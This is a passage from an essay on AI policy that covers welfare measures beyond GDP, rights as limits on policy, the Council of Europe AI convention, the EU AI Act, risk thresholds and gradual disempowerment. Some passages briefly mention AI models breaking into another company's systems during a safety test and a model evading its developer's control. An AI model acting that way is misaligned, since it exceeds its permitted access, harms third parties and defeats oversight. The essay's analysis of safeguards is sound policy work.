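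Cowen also wants governments to protect the environment, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Governments could pursue his version of growth by maximising output within a cap on emissions or water use. O'Neill and colleagues would go further and make "enough" the goal, meeting every need and pursuing no single aim to the extreme. They limit their criticism of growth to wealthy nations, so the dispute hardly affects countries where many people still lack food, medicine or electricity.

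### When growth stops being a good stand-in for welfare

GDP growth is a useful guide to welfare as long as most people share in it, extra goods still improve their lives noticeably, and the growth does not put the future at risk. AI could undermine any of these conditions while GDP rises faster than ever. A government would then need other indicators to detect the change.

The table divides the tenfold rise in output discussed earlier among 100 people. Ninety are workers who own no capital, and ten are owners who do not work. The last column assumes that the government transfers 10% of the owners' income to the workers. The *equivalent equal income* is the amount that, if everyone received it, would produce the same average well-being under log utility as the actual incomes.

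| Measure | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average income | $50,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Median income | $33,300 | $16,700 | $70,600 |
| Income of each owner | $200,000 | $4.85 million | $4.37 million |
| Equivalent equal income | $39,900 | $29,400 | $106,600 |

Output and average income do not distinguish between the last two columns, but median income does. It is easy to understand and barely affected by a few very high incomes, though it does not measure how the poorest are doing. Equivalent equal income reflects everyone's income, but its value depends on assuming log utility. Either measure should count taxes, benefits and free public services, because people may depend far more on benefits and services if wages fall. Healthy life expectancy would capture the medical gains that matter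 so much in Jones's model.

None of these measures reflects the risk of catastrophe, so a country could report rising incomes and longer lives every year until one happened. Jones multiplies well-being by the chance of survival to get a single figure, but experts disagree so much about that chance that the figure would mostly depend on whose estimate the government chose. It is better to report test results, security failures and other evidence of risk separately, and to require that a policy meet standards for both welfare and safety.

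O'Neill and colleagues propose replacing GDP with the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring sets minimum standards for needs such as health, education and employment, and its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. A society does well when it meets the minimum standards without crossing the planetary boundaries, and success on one standard cannot make up for failure on another. In their hypothetical AI scenario, health, education, energy access and connectivity improve, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. Unlike GDP, the Doughnut shows these losses. To judge whether the scenario is better than the present, people would still have to decide which standards matter most and how much failure to tolerate.

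A government can act before it knows which forecast of wages is right. It could use median income as a signpost and pass a law now that starts a transfer from owners of capital to households if median income falls for two years while output rises. If Cowen is right about modest growth and continued employment, the transfer would probably never start. If wages collapse as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, it would start without a new political fight against owners who had become far more powerful.

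Investors who expected the transfer might invest less or move their capital abroad, so the rule would probably reduce growth somewhat. The potential gains are large enough that workers could still be better off with the rule. In the example, if the rule reduced the country's extra output by a third, output would still rise from 100 to 700. With labour's share at 3% and a transfer of 10% of owners' income, workers would receive 89, up from 60 before AI. Without the rule, output would reach 1,000 and workers would receive 30.

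## Individual rights as limits on policy

Cowen would let a government pursue growth only as far as human rights allow. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For Nozick, a right is a *constraint*, a limit on what anyone may do to a person, which holds even when violating it would bring better results overall. A government whose goal was to minimise unjust imprisonment would jail one innocent person if this kept five others from being unjustly jailed, whereas a government that treated the right as a constraint would refuse.

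In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a slightly weaker version of Robert Nozick's view that rights constrain policy. He compared rights to trumps in a card game because they beat the ordinary reasons for a policy, such as making most people better off. He accepted that a government might still override a right in order to protect other people's rights or prevent a catastrophe. Nozick left open whether constraints give way in a catastrophe, the case that matters most for advanced AI.

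Rights are attractive under deep uncertainty because people can respect them without forecasting everything that will follow. In 2002, German police threatened to hurt a kidnapper unless he revealed where he was holding an 11-year-old boy, who was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the threat had violated the ban on inhuman treatment, which has no exception even for saving a life. An officer who obeys that ban doesn't have to estimate whether the victim is alive or whether the threat will work.

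By contrast, anyone who judges an act by its total consequences has to consider effects that may last for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, this difficulty is arguably most severe for theories that count every consequence.

But constraints usually leave several policies open. Suppose officials add a fourth option to the earlier choice between permitting, restricting and halting AI development: a halt that police enforce by searching private homes for computer chips without a warrant. This option does best in the dangerous future, but a constraint against such searches rules it out before anyone considers probabilities. The minister must still use some other rule to choose among the remaining three.

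### Rights in European and international law

Most legal rights are weaker than Nozick's constraints. Courts let governments limit privacy, property or free expression if the limit passes a *proportionality test*. The limit must serve a legitimate aim, help achieve it, and burden the right no more than necessary. Its benefits must also justify the remaining burden.

Suppose a government wants to stop people from planning biological attacks with chatbots, and orders developers to send every conversation to the police. The aim is legitimate and the order would probably help. If developers could catch as many plots by screening only questions about dangerous biology, the order would fail in court because it is unnecessary. If screening caught slightly fewer, the court would have to weigh the extra missed plots against everyone else's privacy.

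The test therefore requires some of the forecasts that constraints avoid, since a court has to judge how well each measure would work. When the evidence is uncertain, courts often defer to legislators. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld pandemic curfews in 2021 because parliament had relied on a plausible assessment while the science was unsettled. A government could defend strict controls on AI in the same way.

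The Council of Europe's framework convention (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The Council, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Each party must keep its use of AI consistent with human rights. People must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped. Each party must also consider banning or suspending uses that it finds incompatible with human rights. A party's precautions must reflect the severity and probability of harm, but the convention gives no guidance for when experts dispute the probability.

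The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that signing somewhat improves a government's reputation, while ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

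Even if the convention were in force, it would cover little of the danger from the most advanced systems. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. That exception might cover a case like the July safety test in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but most training runs would fall outside the convention.

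Each state also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

Some rules in the AI Act come close to constraints. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists bans on manipulating people's behaviour, social scoring, predictive policing and reading people's emotions at work or school. With narrow exceptions, the police may not use faces or other bodily features to identify people in public in real time. Other uses that put rights at risk, such as AI in criminal investigations, require testing and human supervision. But according to Sada El-Balad's *لائحة الشفافية للاتحاد الاوروبي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل حيز التنفيذ*, the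 rules did not yet fully cover high-risk uses in health care, education and justice when the European Commission's new enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### Adding rights to Robust Decision Making

The legal scholar Alexander Stanley (2025) proposes combining legal principles with methods such as Robust Decision Making (RDM). *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene* develops the idea for climate policy, but it would also suit AI. The law would require officials to consider all the relevant uncertainties, options and measures of success before analysts run a model. Officials would then state in writing what counts as failure and how they measure robustness, so that a judge could check whether their choice was reasonable.

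Different laws would call for different measures of robustness. Stanley thinks minimum standards may suit essential services such as electricity, and sees proportionality as similar to minimising regret. A court that asks whether a milder policy would have worked compares the government's choice with the alternatives it rejected.

The proposal leaves open whether a right is a measure of success or a constraint on policy. Suppose officials compare two policies for protecting private messages. Under open investigations, with a warrant for each search, criminals steal data from 35,000 people a year. Under secret mass surveillance by the state, criminals steal data from only 5,000, but the police wrongly read the messages of 20,000 other people. If privacy is a measure of success, surveillance is the better policy, with 25,000 violations against 35,000. If privacy is a constraint on the state,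 analysts rule out surveillance before counting violations.

Stanley expects some judges to dismiss computer-generated futures as guesswork. Standards such as "more likely than not" don't work for future events whose probabilities nobody knows. The software that searches for a plan's failures can also be hard to explain in court, and the studies are expensive. Written reasons would help with the first problem, because a judge can ask whether officials considered a serious danger without deciding how likely it was.

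### How much risk of a violation a right allows

Almost any policy has some chance of violating someone's rights. Courts convict some innocent people, and new roads lead to deaths. An absolute right that forbade all risk of a violation would forbid nearly everything, so absolute rights must allow some risk, up to a limit. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that no such limit works.

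In one example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The sniper's moral theory allows killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who does not realise the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent in this sense, and the theory allows up to a 5% risk of killing an innocent person. The sniper may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so the sniper may not shoot both.

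Judging each shot separately would allow the sniper to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both, although the risk is the same.

Governments face this problem on a larger scale. Suppose an AI system picks out suspected bomb-makers and the police freeze their bank accounts, and each suspect has a 4% chance of being innocent. After 100 freezes, there is a 98% chance that the police have wronged at least one person. To keep that chance below 5%, each suspect's chance of being innocent would have to be below 0.05%.

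Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the limit to each person instead of each act. The sniper may then shoot both skiers because neither bears more than a 4% risk of being wronged. But several small risks to the same person can add up to more than the limit. The philosopher Michael Huemer also objects that this rule allows exposing many people to a risk just under the limit but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a limit of 5%, a policy could put 1,000 people at a 4.9% risk, wronging 49 of them on average, but could not put a single person at 5.1%.

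#### Giving rights a weight

A more moderate view gives a right great but finite weight. If killing an innocent person counts as much as failing to save 1,000 people, the sniper may shoot a skier to save ten people when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 1%. The limit is the same for one skier or both, because the benefits and the risks both add up. This solves the problem of the two skiers, but it makes the right depend on estimates of probabilities and stakes.

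That dependence is dangerous when the risk is extinction. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives on average. This moderate view would permit a government to kill up to 79 innocent people to achieve that reduction. An official could therefore justify overriding someone's rights with a speculative argument that doing so would slightly reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

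Some philosophers avoid this by capping the value of good results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives adds at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Even the largest benefit then justifies at most a 10% risk of killing someone, so certain killing is never justified. The reduction of 0.001 percentage points is worth at most 0.001 points, which justifies a risk of only one in a million. The drawback is that additional lives count for almost nothing near the cap.

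#### Judging whole policies

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that risks should be judged as part of a social system, not as single acts. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable, in his view, only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, people accept some danger from other drivers because they also benefit from roads and because traffic laws apply to everyone.

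This reply is most useful for governments, because they make rules for millions of cases at a time. Suppose an AI system checks a million benefit claims for fraud and wrongly accuses 0.1% of claimants, or 1,000 people. If a quick appeal corrects nine errors in ten, 100 people suffer lasting harm. A legislature can limit the number of errors, require appeals, pay compensation and check that errors do not fall mostly on one group.

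The Netherlands lacked such protection when its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, partly because an algorithm had marked their claims as risky. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Council of Europe's convention addresses this kind of failure with a right to contest decisions.

Hansson's condition is harder to meet for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody can appeal or receive compensation after extinction. People could still accept the risk if they thought the benefits were worth it, but they have had no chance to decide.

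### Rights on both sides of AI policy

Supporters and opponents of strict AI policy can both appeal to rights.

| Right | How AI can threaten it | How controls on AI can threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Biological attacks, loss of control | Patients wait longer for new treatments |
| Privacy | Automated tracking of faces, messages and movements | Officials inspect users' conversations and private computers |
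| Expression and research | Automated censorship | Bans on publishing code, model weights or findings |
| Fair procedure | Unexplained decisions about benefits, jobs or arrests | Orders that suspend a product before its maker gets a hearing |

Human rights law limits what states may do, but it also gives them some duty to protect people from others, which such limits alone would not require. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life, because the dead cannot enjoy any other right. It adds that using AI may sometimes be the better way to protect rights, for example by limiting outbreaks of disease. A court could extend the duty to protect people to cover distant and uncertain harm. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. But climate scientists agree far more about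 the danger of climate change than AI researchers do about the risk of extinction from AI.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that controls on AI could permanently expand the state's power over what people build, publish and research. They object in particular to placing burdens on companies whose tools criminals might misuse, rather than on the criminals. They ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would also restrict open-weight models or the movement of researchers between countries.

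They cite two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

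The final bomb-making law shows how a right can improve a rule, because it targets people who intend harm and leaves others free to publish. A similar law for AI would punish people who knowingly help an attacker. That law would not be enough if one attack could kill millions, or if the danger came from a system that its developer could not control. In the second case, the burden would also fall on the company that created the danger, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about responsibility would not apply.

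### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument from liberty is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts a forecaster's odds on a horse race, which a bettor can accept or ignore, with a law, which citizens have to obey. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 because they found its justification unconvincing, not because they had money at stake.

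Their principle suits a world in which people disagree about values as well as facts. It directs governments towards policies that people with different views can accept, such as requiring developers to disclose how they test their systems. It also guards against officials overriding rights based on their own private estimates of catastrophic risk.

The strongest reply is that AI developers impose danger on people who never agreed to it. If a company builds a system that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. A government relies on that belief if it allows the work, just as it relies on the opposite belief if it forbids the work. If every policy rests on a belief that some reasonable people reject, the principle gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

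Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two cases differ because the state uses force against the developer when it imposes a ban, but uses no force against the neighbours when it permits development. That difference favours liberty when the evidence is thin. It doesn't give developers a right to take whatever risks they like, because a liberal state protects people from each other as well as from itself. For example, it forbids people to store dynamite in a flat even if no explosion has happened there.

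Anyone can check that dynamite explodes, but the case that AI could cause human extinction rests partly on arguments that nobody has been able to test. A government could meet its obligation to developers by basing the strictness of its rules on evidence that outsiders can examine. A theoretical argument might justify requiring developers to report test results, and a demonstration that a model can evade its developer's control might justify suspending it. This approach would address most of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, but it fails if the first clear demonstration of the danger is a catastrophe.

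Compensation could make precaution fairer. Nozick thought a society may forbid a risky activity if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. A state that stopped researchers from publishing model weights could compensate them with supervised access to the models, so that they could continue their work.

### When the state no longer needs its people's work

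Legal rights depend on people who are able and willing to enforce them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, rulers and owners lose a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and satisfied.

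This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each company or ministry that replaces its staff with AI may act lawfully and sensibly, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For example, companies that need few workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies' taxes has reason to listen.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that rulers with large oil incomes can neglect their people because they do not depend on the people's work or taxes.

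The earlier example of falling labour income shows how much less the government could depend on workers for revenue. If it taxes both wages and owners' income at the rates used there, workers provide 71% of its revenue before AI and 5% afterwards. A tax strike by all workers would bankrupt the state before AI but barely affect it afterwards.

#### The historical evidence

Some history supports the argument. Medieval English kings summoned parliaments partly because they needed consent to taxes. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required mass conscription and women's work in factories. Dictators also need people to carry out their orders. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers refused to attack the crowds protecting rebel officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fell from power. Automated soldiers would refuse only if someone designed them to.

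The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were linked to less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, some since 1800, and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison, because even they need many people to run the rest of the economy.

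Valuable labour does not always bring rights. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across Europe. Wages rose and serfdom declined in much of the west, but landlords in the east later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and denied them rights. People's power to withhold work seems to protect them, rather than the value of that work to someone else. If machines did all the work, rulers would lose a motive for forced labour, but people would also lose the power to strike.

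Another objection is that rich democracies protect many people who do no paid work, including children, retired people and people with severe disabilities. This shows that moral beliefs and votes matter as well as economic value. But these groups live among workers who care about them and expect to grow old, so their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

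The argument also assumes that labour will lose its value, which Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor all doubt will happen soon. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that employment and wages were still rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. History gives reason to expect that rights would become less secure if people were no longer needed, but no society has yet been in that position.

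### Property and the right to work

Property rights become more important when most income comes from owning things, and more contentious because a strict right to property would protect the few who own the machines. Nozick regarded taxes on earnings as similar to forced labour. Such a view would forbid the transfer from owners to workers in the earlier example, even though each owner would still have more than 20 times their pre-AI income after the transfer.

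Nozick accepted that nobody may acquire natural resources in a way that leaves others worse off, which might justify some payment from owners of land, minerals or energy. Human rights law is much more flexible. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions but expressly allows states to collect taxes. A government could therefore respect legal property rights and still share the income from AI.

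The right to work would need even more rethinking. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right to the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work, but does not guarantee anyone a particular job. The Council of Europe's AI convention adds little, since it does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI, according to its *Explanatory Report* (2024).

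If companies no longer needed workers, public payments could replace wages and a state job guarantee could give people an occupation. Neither would restore the power workers have because their work is needed. A state could stop paying people whose work it does not need and lose nothing. The covenant's separate rights to social security and an adequate standard of living would then matter more than the right to work, and those rights would depend on people's political power.

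### Entrenching rights or leaving them open to revision

People who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to secure their rights while they still have it. They can do this by *entrenching* a right, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament. Alaska shows the difference this can make. Its constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend the fund has paid residents since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

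Entrenchment can also make a mistake harder to correct. The US Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that provision until then. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, ruling that it violated their freedom of contract. The judges were applying an old idea of liberty to an industrial economy in which a single baker had little bargaining power. If AI changes society as much as industrialization did, some of today's rights may suit the new society equally badly. Stanley raises a related worry that a law setting out an adaptive policy may constrain later legislators by committing the government to future actions.

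In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons question even the right to democracy. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and thought they would guarantee everyone an equal share of political power. Porter and Gibbons argue that such people would care greatly about preventing extinction, and that democracy may not always be the best way to do so. But doubts about democracy do not show that any alternative would be safer, since a dictator who misjudged the danger would be harder to remove than an elected leader.

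Whether to entrench a right depends largely on which mistakes people could correct later. Suppose an entrenched right that proves mistaken does a country 5 points of harm before a large majority repeals it, while losing a right that people turn out to need does 100 points of harm because they no longer have the power to win it back. If the right has a 60% chance of proving mistaken, the expected harm from entrenching it is 3 points. Entrenchment is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing a right that people need by at least 3 percentage points.

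This reasoning favours entrenching the rights that let people change their minds, such as voting, free speech, access to independent courts and protection from secret surveillance. It gives much less support to entrenching today's distribution of property or a particular rule about AI models, which people should be able to revise as they learn more. Similarly, German legislators can amend most of the constitution by a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but they may not abolish the principles of human dignity and democracy.

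The calculation assumes that entrenching rights in a constitution protects them, but a constitution cannot stop a government if the police and army obey that government unconditionally. A country that wants its rights to last would therefore also have to decide who can switch off the state's AI systems. It could require armed or investigative systems to refuse orders that a court has forbidden, and let inspectors independent of the government test whether the systems do so.
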